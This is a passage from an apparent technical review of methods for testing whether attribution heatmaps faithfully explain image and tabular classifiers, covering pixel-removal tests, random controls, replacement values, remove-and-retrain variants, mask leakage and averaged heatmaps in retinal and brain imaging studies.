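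A random order can be a harsh comparison for Grad-CAM. Removing scattered random pixels damages the texture of the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM's top pixels form a compact blob. Moving a blob of the same shape to random positions would be a closer control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) instead uses another attribution method as its control, RISE, from the 2018 paper of that name. RISE covers random parts of an image and records the class score, without using the network's internals. If a heatmap computed from those internals is no more faithful than RISE's, access to them has brought no benefit.

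*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) also includes controls other than a random order. The researchers built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and compared heatmaps with random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and the image's edges. They counted a heatmap as better only if the confidence interval for its advantage lay entirely above zero. They computed this interval by resampling whole scenes, because their 368 edited photographs showed only 217 distinct scenes and near-duplicates are not independent evidence.

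Of the seventeen maps Kuturin and colleagues tested on their final detector, twelve beat random noise on edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones. No Grad-CAM variant showed an advantage. On an earlier detector, which classed 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, none of the maps beat random noise. So an ablation test can fail because the model barely responds to the relevant content or because the attribution method is poor. Kuturin and colleagues treat beating the controls as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

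The advantage over random removal also depends on the images. Samek and colleagues found a smaller advantage for cluttered scenes than for photographs of single objects. They suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so random removal also removes some of it.

### The distribution-shift objection

The main objection to these tests is distribution shift. The output may fall because the model reacts badly to grey squares, rather than because it has lost information it needed. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) compare such reactions to those caused by adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a model fail. Removing pixels that the model does not need could then still cause a large drop in the output.

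An attribution method could even score well because its removals are unusually disruptive. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a likely case on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Maps based on the gradient and on Guided Backpropagation were close to random at locating the relevant region, yet removing their top pixels sharply reduced the model's confidence. The study suggests that the maps' grid-like patterns disrupted the predictions without identifying relevant content. Cai and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Wang showing that one can optimise the order of removal for the test itself. An order chosen to change the prediction as much as possible may not explain how the model reached it.

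A random control removes part of this problem, since random removals also produce strange inputs. It would remove all of it only if random and heatmap removals were equally strange, and the grid-like patterns suggest they are not. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the measured drop as the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to removal artefacts. It uses random rankings to help estimate the second part and gives a range for the first, not a single value. The outputs of an unchanged model don't seem to support a much more precise estimate without further assumptions.

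Distribution shift can be present before any pixels are removed. Samek and colleagues tested a classifier on SUN397 that had been trained on another collection, MIT Places. The gradient did poorly on SUN397, but on new images from MIT Places it beat a random order, at least for the first removals. They attribute the poor result to the difference between the collections, because a gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to an input, and the model had not learned to behave sensibly around SUN397 images.

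### What to put in place of a removed feature

The replacement value should destroy the information in a feature without adding anything new. No common choice does both reliably.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | All content, unless it was already black | Hard-edged holes; dark pixels don't change |
| Mean or median | Differences from the typical value | Flat patches; typical values hardly change |
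| Blur | Fine detail | Colour and rough shape may be enough to recognise the object |
| Random noise | Nearly all content | Strong texture unlike natural images |
| Values from other samples | The link between this feature and this sample | Impossible combinations, such as a retired six-year-old |
| Generated infill | The original content | The generator may restore the object or add a new one |

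Samek and colleagues compared four of these choices on SUN397, using LRP heatmaps. The classifier could still recognise images after their most relevant regions were blurred, and its performance did not drop abruptly when each pixel was replaced with the average colour at its position. Two kinds of noise removed information much more effectively. They also reduced performance more when applied to the least relevant regions, but the area between the curves for the most and least relevant regions was still larger than with blur or the mean. Samek and colleagues treat a large area as a sign of a good replacement value, a good heatmap and a good classifier, so a small area does not show which of the three is at fault.

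On tabular data, Hameed and colleagues tried replacing features with the median, a random value from the same column of the training data, or the most distant value available. On the synthetic dataset, the most distant value made the model's performance collapse within the first 15% of features and fall below that of a model trained on shuffled labels. They measured the area by which the curves fell below that level, counting only features that ranked above the random columns. With separate rankings, the average area was 0.007 for the median, 0.008 for the random value and 0.024 for the most distant value. With a global ranking, it was 0.003, 0.004 and 0.012. Judged by the steepness of the curve, the explanations would have looked excellent with the most distant value.

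Categorical features need special care because software usually turns a column such as marital status into several columns of zeros and ones. Replacing each of these with its mean produces impossible values, such as 0.47 for "married". Hameed and colleagues instead added up the scores for all the columns of one feature and replaced the feature with another valid value, which gave smoother curves.

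More realistic replacements for images require more complex methods. *IBO* (2024), a study of microscope images of tissue, finds that sampling colours from the image itself preserves its statistics better than using the mean, but can still leave artefacts. It therefore fills the gap with generated tissue. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces the top-ranked regions using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes to the class it originally ranked second. It replaces patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the generator works poorly on isolated pixels, and it stops at 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often produces the second class by simply adding another object. Cai and colleagues object more generally that using a generator gives up precise control over what changes.

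Noisy linear imputation, which takes less computation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it in both orders of removal, alongside a test that fills the gaps with the mean colour.

Because results can depend on the replacement value, some recent studies use more than one. *MambaLIFT* (2026) proposes an attribution method for the image model VMamba and tests it on 1,000 images. The method beat an existing one when the mean colour replaced the pixels, and the study then repeated the test with blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also uses two replacements, while *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blurred replacements. An average is less sensitive to one bad choice, but it hides any change in how the methods rank, so separate results are more informative. Kuturin and colleagues used a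 single replacement strategy and say this limits what their results show.

Researchers also disagree about whether the test should use the same replacement value as the attribution method. Cai and colleagues argue that it should, because scores are only meaningful relative to their reference value, and a test with a different value may penalise correct scores. Hameed and colleagues vary the two values separately to tell whether a method does well because its scores are good or because the test repeats its assumptions. The method and the test can be almost the same calculation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* notes that a method which scores features by zeroing them should in theory be unbeatable at deletion if the test measures the change in probability.

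The answer partly depends on what the researcher wants to know. Chen and colleagues explained predictions of mortality for older men relative to other older men, then replaced features with the average for that group. Scores computed against the group did substantially better than scores computed against the general population. This supports using the group scores for that question, but doesn't show that they are better in general. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes a similar argument about the whole field. It argues that the concept of faithfulness doesn't specify which inputs to compare, so researchers must justify their choice by the intended use, and that different tests can disagree even when neither contains a measurement error.

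### Training the model on inputs with missing features

Brocki and Chung trained the model on the replacement value instead of looking for one that resembled its usual inputs. In half of the training batches, they set randomly chosen pixels and small squares to zero, the same value they would use in the test. On three image datasets, they compared the resulting classifiers with ordinary ones and with ones trained by random erasing, an established technique that blanks out one rectangle per image.

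They scored each attribution method by the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves. The results for Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes, include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

| Ranking of pixels | Ordinary training | Training with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
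| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

With ordinary training, squared SmoothGrad gives the best ranking, and keeping the signs of Integrated Gradients seems to make its ranking worse. When models are trained with missing pixels, the signed rankings are more than twice as good as the rest. The least-important-first curves suggest why. Removing the most negative pixels first should raise the score for the class, but it did so only in the models trained with missing pixels. In the others the score fell immediately, presumably because the damage from zeroed pixels outweighed the benefit. Random removal produced no such rise in any of the models, so the new training had not simply taught them to raise their scores whenever pixels were missing.

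With random erasing, the scores fell as quickly as with ordinary training. This is not very surprising, since training on images with one blank rectangle each does not expose a model to thousands of scattered black pixels. Even the new training covers only random patterns, so removing pixels according to a heatmap could still cause artefacts if their arrangement is unusual.

Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The procedure also produces a different model, which is a larger problem for auditors. The new classifier may rely on different pixels than the original, so the test cannot validate heatmaps of a model already in use. However, the procedure needs only one training run and no heatmaps in advance, whereas the better-known remedy for distribution shift trains a new model on each altered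 version of the dataset.

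## Removing features and training the model again

A retraining test removes features and then trains the model again on the altered inputs before measuring its performance, so that the model is not tested on a kind of input absent from its training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain").

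### The 2018 experiments

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every image, in the test set as well as the training set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with randomly chosen pixels and compare the two accuracies.

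If the heatmaps mark pixels that matter, removing those pixels should cost the new classifier more accuracy than removing random ones.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. They removed the top-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels, and also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five ResNet-50 classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Few other groups could run that many. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10 and ruled out ImageNet because it would take too much compute. Testing eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, took 120 runs.

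New ImageNet classifiers trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced at random still reached a surprisingly high 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy at the same level of removal was 0.5%. Most of that drop probably came from unfamiliar inputs, because the remaining pixels held enough information to train a fairly good classifier.

The heatmaps did much worse than expected. On Food 101, classifiers trained on intact images scored 84.5%. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers when only 10% of the pixels remain. A good ranking should produce low accuracy in the first column and high accuracy in the second.

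| Ranking | Lowest-ranked 10% left (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Edge filter, which uses no model | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% | 73.1% |

By the ROAR measure, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and averaging noisy gradients with SmoothGrad made the results even worse. Results on the other two datasets were similar, though Guided Backpropagation slightly beat random removal on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Only squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, clearly beat random removal.

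These are results from 2018, and researchers have since found several ways in which ROAR can give a good heatmap a bad score.

### When another feature can take over

The simplest problem is redundancy. Suppose a table has ten columns, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical. The model relies mainly on $x_1$, ignores $x_2$ and uses the other eight slightly. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first and $x_2$ last. Setting $x_1$ to its mean ruins the original model's predictions, but removing it and retraining doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model uses $x_2$. Accuracy collapses only at the tenth removal. A random order removes both copies after about seven removals on average, so the correct ranking does worse than a random one on this test.

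Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features is removed. They recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. In the ten-column example the drop comes at the very end, so it is no evidence in favour of $x_1$. They also advise that if a model explicitly selects its features, the researcher should mask the ignored ones before retraining. Masking would solve the problem in the example, but they consider it unnecessary for deep networks because these let every input contribute. However, a deep network can still give one of two copies very little weight.

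According to *GANMEX* (2020), AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR measures a series of new ones and indicates more about which features are key in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each sample has 16 features. All of them contain the same random noise in different amounts, and four also contain the signal that determines the label. The researchers deliberately ranked the 12 features without signal first and removed features from a linear model in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until those 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR exposes the bad ranking.

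But a least-squares model gives the 12 features some weight, because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other four. The ordinary ablation correctly showed a drop in performance, since the original model depended on these features, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model didn't need them.

With tabular data, a researcher can also remove a single column, retrain the model and compare the accuracy. When González did this with the source-gene column, accuracy barely fell, although five kinds of model had given that column most of the attribution. A hospital could use this test to find out how much accuracy it would lose if it stopped collecting a sensitive measurement. The test doesn't show whether the current model uses the measurement, because it evaluates a different model that was trained without it.

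Recursive feature elimination, an older technique, also retrains the model, but does so repeatedly on smaller and smaller sets of features. It is designed to find important features, not to check an existing ranking. Hooker and colleagues point out that removing one pixel at a time would require far too many training runs for images.

A drop in accuracy after retraining is easier to interpret than no drop. If accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random features, the removed features held information that the remaining ones could not replace, and an accurate original model very likely used it. If accuracy barely falls, the removed features may have been irrelevant, or the remaining ones may have held the same information.

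### Negative scores that survive removal

Cai and colleagues argue that much of the 2018 result comes from the order in which ROAR removes pixels. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain until the end, and these can contain a lot of information.

Suppose a blue background appears in 90 of 100 ship photographs, in 30 of 100 aeroplane photographs and nowhere else. The classifier treats blue as evidence for "ship", so blue pixels score positively in the ship photographs and negatively in the aeroplane ones. Removing the top-ranked pixels therefore removes the blue from the ship photographs but not from the aeroplane ones. Aeroplanes made up 25% of the photographs with a blue background in the original dataset, but they make up all of them in the altered one. The new classifier can learn to identify aeroplanes by their blue backgrounds.

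Cai and colleagues call such features secondary evidence. They use mutual information, $I(S;y)$, which is how much a set of features $S$ reduces uncertainty about whether the class is $y$. If $S_1$ is the primary evidence for $y$, then $S_2$ is secondary evidence when, for some other class $y^*$,

$$I(S_1;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$$

They prove that $I(S_2;y)$ increases when the highest-scoring features are removed first, in the situation from the example, where the removal takes $S_2$ out of every image of the other class and leaves it in every image of class $y$. The proof uses an approximation at one step.

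Even pixels on the object itself can have negative scores. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, so a feature can raise the score for the right class and still lower its probability. Say a wheel raises the score for "car" from 3 to 4 and the score for "truck" from 1 to 3. With only these two classes, the probability of "car" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. In general, if a feature adds $a_y$ to the score for class $y$, this happens when

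$$1 < e^{a_y} < \mathbb{E}_{y^* \neq y}\big[e^{a_{y^*}}\big]$$

where the average over the other classes uses their probabilities without the feature. Cai and colleagues show a handwritten 7 in which the negatively scored pixels form a 1, and a 9 in which they form a 4. A new classifier can learn to recognise these leftovers.

The Food 101 figures fit this account. With Integrated Gradients, a model retrained on only the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels reached 80.9% accuracy, and one retrained on the highest-ranked 10% reached 82.4%, compared with about 68% for random pixels. Both ends of the ranking were informative, as one would expect if the bottom contained large negative scores. But the signs can't explain everything. Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores, so that pixels were ranked only by the size of their scores, and the basic methods then did only slightly better than random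 removal and did not come close to squared SmoothGrad.

### Keeping the top features and retraining less

Cai and colleagues propose several changes. The most direct is to remove features in order of absolute score, so that strong evidence goes first whichever class it supports. Another is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain. A heatmap then does well if its top-ranked features are useful, even if it ranks other useful features low. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this but thought it separated the methods poorly. Cai and colleagues reply that the 2018 comparison exaggerated how well ROAR separated the methods because it mixed signed and unsigned rankings.

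They also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the existing model on the altered images. Their fastest version trains only the last layer, the classification head, and freezes the rest. It needs 10% of the training images and 10% of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the frozen layers come from the original model, the result is also more informative about that model.

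The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the features removed. The original classifier scored 94.4%.

| Test | Better result | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Low | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| Keep top features, retrain | High | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Keep top features, fine-tune whole model | High | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
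| Keep top features, fine-tune last layer | High | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Remove by absolute score, fine-tune last layer | Low | 19.1% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.7% |

Every heatmap again does worse than random in ROAR. Integrated Gradients comes first in all three tests that keep the top features, on CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets. In the last row, no method beats random removal on CIFAR-10 at this level. Integrated Gradients does well in the same test on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it lowers accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 32.9% for random removal.

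Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the top and bottom of a ranking directly, because the features a good method ranks highest should matter more than those it ranks lowest. Integrated Gradients passes this test on CIFAR-10, with 83.9% against 79.5%. The gradient and SmoothGrad both narrowly fail.

With random removal, accuracy was 63.3% after full retraining but 19.1% after fine-tuning only the last layer, so the frozen layers still handled the unfamiliar images poorly. Last-layer fine-tuning stays closer to the original model partly because it leaves in some of the distribution shift that ROAR was meant to eliminate.

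The evidence for the new tests is also somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to be the best of the three methods on theoretical grounds, and they treat the tests' agreement with this expectation as evidence for the tests. They then tested larger models on ImageNet by keeping the top half of the features and fine-tuning the last layer. With ResNet-50, accuracy was 50.1% when Integrated Gradients chose the features and 38.1% when they were chosen at random. With SwinT, a transformer, the gap was smaller (52.0% against 45.4%), and when they removed the top half instead, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random.

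They attribute this failure to the method. One possible cause is cancellation. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one would change the output. Adding noise along the path reduces this effect, and a smoothed version of the method preserved 68.5% on SwinT. This result supports their explanation, but without an independent measure of faithfulness, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the method or the test.

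### Masks that reveal the label

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem that keeping the top features does not solve. The mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels, can itself reveal the class. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of images in one class and the right side in the other. The new classifier can then get every answer right from the position of the blank area alone, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

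Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels the second if the classifier can't tell from the altered image where the gaps are. But when a single colour fills all the gaps, a small network can locate them almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero.

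To measure how much the masks reveal, the researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. This may be because the original model helped to produce each mask, so the mask can contain information about that model's answer. Leakage is therefore a second possible explanation for the high accuracies in the Food 101 table, and those figures alone don't show how much is due to leakage and how much to negative scores. In tests that keep the top features, high accuracy is a good result, so leakage from the mask's shape can improve a heatmap's score instead of lowering it.

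Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the gaps by filling them with noisy linear imputation. This gives each of a missing pixel's four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together.

Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 from two tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, so a method's rank in one did not predict its rank in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. ROAD therefore omits retraining, and evaluating one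 method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

Agreement between the two orders of removal is reassuring, but there is evidence that the tests share a bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM scored slightly better in ROAR than the study's own method, whose maps were sharper. Smoothing those maps removed the difference. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more generally. They processed heatmaps without using the model or the data, which could not add information about the model but often improved the ROAR score anyway. They attribute this to a bias toward blurry masks, which they also find in ROAD.

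A likely reason is that a missing pixel's neighbours usually contain much the same information. Scattered gaps leave those neighbours in place, while a compact gap removes them too. This may also partly explain squared SmoothGrad's success in 2018, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed pixels all over the image.

An averaged ranking avoids the leak as long as every sample loses the same features. $M$ is then constant, so $I(C;M)$ and $I(C;M \mid x')$ are both zero, and the new model can learn only from the remaining values. Averaging within classes brings the leak back. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) ran ROAR on brain recordings with relevance maps averaged separately for each facial emotion and for participants with and without autism. If each recording gets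 the mask for its own emotion and the model has to recognise the emotion, it can do so from the mask alone.

### A retraining test for averaged scores

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applies ROAR to averaged scores on tabular data. The paper proposes an attribution method of the same name, which starts from the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's score and filters it through a matrix averaged over all $n$ training samples:

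$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Here $M$ is a matrix, not a mask. The method keeps only the directions in which the training gradients tend to be large, which gives a simplified matrix $M_K$. A feature's score is its difference from the training mean multiplied by its entry in the filtered gradient $gM_K$. On three artificial datasets with known important features, the method gave less weight to irrelevant features than SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients or InputXGradient (the gradient multiplied by the input) did.

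Katakam converts each training sample's scores into non-negative shares and averages them to get a single ranking of the features. Katakam then replaces the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of features with their training means, in both the training and test data, and trains a new network on the result. The 200 training runs took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The procedure avoids two of the problems with image ROAR, because there are no negative shares to survive removal and every sample has the same mask.

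The datasets are Adult and Credit Card Default, which records whether bank clients failed to pay. The original network's accuracy was 81.5% on Adult and 77.4% on Credit Card Default. Katakam reports the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 50% removal, where a smaller area is better. Dividing the area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy, so the table also shows the average loss in percentage points.

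| Method | Adult: area | Adult: average loss | Credit: area | Credit: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 2.7 | 0.3813 | 1.1 |
| InputXGradient | 0.3942 | 2.7 | 0.3834 | 0.7 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 2.5 | 0.3743 | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 2.0 | 0.3755 | 2.3 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 1.4 | 0.3787 | 1.7 |

Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, because the areas on Adult differ by only about 1.7%. That difference is small mainly because the areas include the accuracy that remained under every ranking. If we compare only the accuracy lost, the best method's ranking removed about twice as much as the worst's on Adult, and LIME's removed more than three times as much as InputXGradient's on Credit. But the order of the methods changes between the two datasets, and neighbouring methods often differ by no more than the variation between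 runs, so the results don't favour any one method overall.

The results also lack a random control, so the table can't show that any of the rankings is better than chance. In the public Credit dataset, about 78% of the clients did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate than the original network. This makes accuracy a poor measure of how much information is lost when features are removed from that dataset.

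Redundancy also remains a problem. Adult's 104 columns include a separate one for each marital status. If the "married" column is removed, a new network can reconstruct it, because a person with a zero in every other marital-status column must be married. Treating all the columns of one feature as a unit, as Hameed and colleagues did, would prevent this.

With four of the five methods, accuracy on Adult rose to about 82% after the first removals. Katakam suggests that the new networks switched to correlated features. That would explain why accuracy did not fall, but the rise suggests that the original network had overfitted to some of the removed columns.

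Despite these problems, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call ROAR and the variant that keeps the top features "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because they control for distribution shift, though they note that retraining takes a lot of computation. That is a good reason to prefer ROAR when unfamiliar inputs are the main worry. It does not help when the data contain substitutes for the features the model uses, and ablating the unchanged model is then more relevant. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining as only one of several checks on a new method, alongside ordinary ablation, tests that account for mask leakage, and a test of whether the heatmaps locate the object.

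## Averaging heatmaps when images line up

A pixel position in an ordinary photograph has no fixed meaning, unlike the column "age" or the word "refund". Heatmaps for a thousand photographs of ships may correctly mark bows, masts and funnels, but these fall in different places in each picture and blur together in the average. Because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, the average will mostly mark the centre of the frame. An average over photographs of dogs would look much the same, so you can't learn much from either map about what the classifier uses.

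Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) point out in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* that many medical images avoid this problem. They introduced the term "aligned" for images that share one coordinate system. Chest X-rays are nearly aligned without any processing, and images from a camera fixed to a car may be partly aligned. Cropping each photograph to the object would help with the ships, but a ship seen from the front would still not match one seen from the side.

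### Heatmaps of the retina

Engelmann and colleagues worked with ultra-widefield photographs of the retina from a hospital in Himeji, Japan. Left and right eyes are mirror images, so they flipped the photographs of right eyes. They then averaged 1,714 of the photographs to see whether landmarks were still visible. The optic disc, where blood vessels pass through the retina, appeared as a single bright spot. Without the flipping, the average showed two discs.

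They chose three diseases that affect different parts of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, so its signs should lie close to the optic disc. Diabetic retinopathy causes small haemorrhages anywhere on the retina, and abnormal new vessels mainly around the disc. Retinal detachment can also occur anywhere but is more common in the quadrant that appears at the upper right of the flipped images.

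The data contained 4,894 healthy images, 3,261 with diabetic retinopathy, 2,440 with glaucoma and 933 with retinal detachment. The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 70% of them and kept each patient's images in a single part of the split. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On test images, the model reached 0.98 for retinal detachment, 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.92 for glaucoma.

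For each disease $l$, the researchers took the Grad-CAM heatmaps $E_i^l$ of the $n(l)$ held-out images that really showed the disease. They weighted each heatmap by the probability $\hat{p}_i(l)$ that the model gave to the disease, and averaged:

$$E^{l} = \frac{1}{n(l)} \sum_{i=1}^{n(l)} \hat{p}_i(l)\, E_i^{l}$$

The weights reduce noise because Grad-CAM maps for a disease are very noisy in images where the model gives that disease a low probability. For the same reason, the average leaves out images without the disease. These images could otherwise dominate the map of a rare condition.

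The overall map is the plain average of the three disease maps, which keeps the more common diseases from outweighing the 933 images of retinal detachment. The diseases still don't count quite equally, because the formula divides by the number of images instead of the sum of the weights. This makes the map fainter for a disease that the model predicts less confidently.

The disease maps mostly matched medical knowledge. The glaucoma map was bright mainly around the disc. The diabetic retinopathy map was also brightest there but spread further across the retina, and the retinal detachment map was brightest at the upper right. Unexpectedly, the glaucoma map also marked the left and right edges of the retina, and the retinal detachment map marked the bottom right corner of the image, which shows no retina. Engelmann and colleagues later found published evidence of changes on one side of the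 retina in glaucoma, but they are unsure whether it explains the marked edges.

### Erasing and restoring the image

To check the overall map, Engelmann and colleagues used it to rank all pixel positions and then ablated the same positions in every image. They erased the least important 5% first, then the next 5%, and so on until the image was blank, measuring the AUC at each step without retraining. In a second run, they started with a blank image and restored the regions in the same order, from least to most important. They call the procedure Progressive Erasing Plus Progressive Restoration. The two runs correspond to the two orders of removal used for ablation curves, but with one ranking for the whole dataset.

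Erased pixels were replaced with random noise because the model had already seen noise in training, where random erasing covered 5% to 40% of an image with noise rectangles. The later steps erased far more than that, so the unfamiliar inputs may have lowered some of the results, but they can't easily explain a high result.

The model performed almost as well with half of the image erased. For glaucoma, the most important 5% of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8. In the second run, performance rose almost steadily as regions were restored. The outer regions alone gave good results for glaucoma, but the AUC still jumped when the last 5%, which contains the optic disc, was restored. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the outer regions duplicate some of the information in the centre. Erasing in only one direction might not have revealed this.

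The least important 5% shows no retina, so a model given only those regions and noise should do no better than guessing. It still reached AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7. The pattern of erased pixels can't have revealed the answer, because it was the same in every image. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since even the rarest disease had roughly 140 test images. The borders of the photographs therefore seem to differ between patients with and without these diseases. This difference would be an artefact, perhaps of how staff took the pictures, though the study does not identify a cause. Engelmann and colleagues recommend investigating it before using the model in practice.

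They also note that erasing these borders from otherwise complete images did little harm. Ranking them last was therefore correct in the sense that the model did not need them. Only the restoration run, which showed the borders on their own, revealed that they held information despite their low rank and that the model had learned something from them.

The first result is hard to judge because the study has no control ranking. Keeping an ellipse in the middle of the frame would also preserve most of the retina and remove the borders, and it might do as well as the heatmap when half the image is erased. The glaucoma result is stronger evidence, because a random 5% of the image would seldom include the whole disc. The test also used only the overall map. Erasing pixels in the order of the retinal detachment map would have tested more directly whether the model relied on that empty corner.

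### Registration and recentring

Images that are not already aligned need a common frame. Brain researchers usually create one by registration, which moves, rotates and sometimes warps each scan to match a template brain. If the template comes with an atlas of named regions, they can also look up which structure a bright spot belongs to.

Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, registered MRI scans of people whose brains pathologists later examined at autopsy. They trained a network to predict six kinds of disease-related change from the scan. To see which parts of the scan the network used, they made occlusion maps with cubes of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). They averaged the maps voxel by voxel over 100 test subjects, and did the same with five other attribution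 methods.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the averages with a conventional statistical map of where grey matter volume is associated with each disease. For tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, two of the attribution methods marked the temporal lobes, as did the statistical map. But the attribution methods did not agree strongly with one another. Several maps marked the brain stem, which is not a typical site of early Alzheimer's disease. Many were also much brighter on one side of the brain, although none of these diseases usually affects one side more. With occlusion, the intact region on the other side may compensate for the covered one, but they have no clear explanation for why one side consistently matters more.

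Some of these maps describe a model that had learned very little. The maps for hippocampal sclerosis emphasised the hippocampus, which the study treats as a sensible result, but the network's balanced accuracy for that condition was only 0.556, where guessing gives 0.5. For Lewy bodies, whose maps were all one-sided, it was 0.541. A map can look anatomically right while the model barely detects the disease, so agreement with anatomy is better evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful to the model. Erasing the marked regions from the scans, as in the retina study, would have tested the averages more directly.

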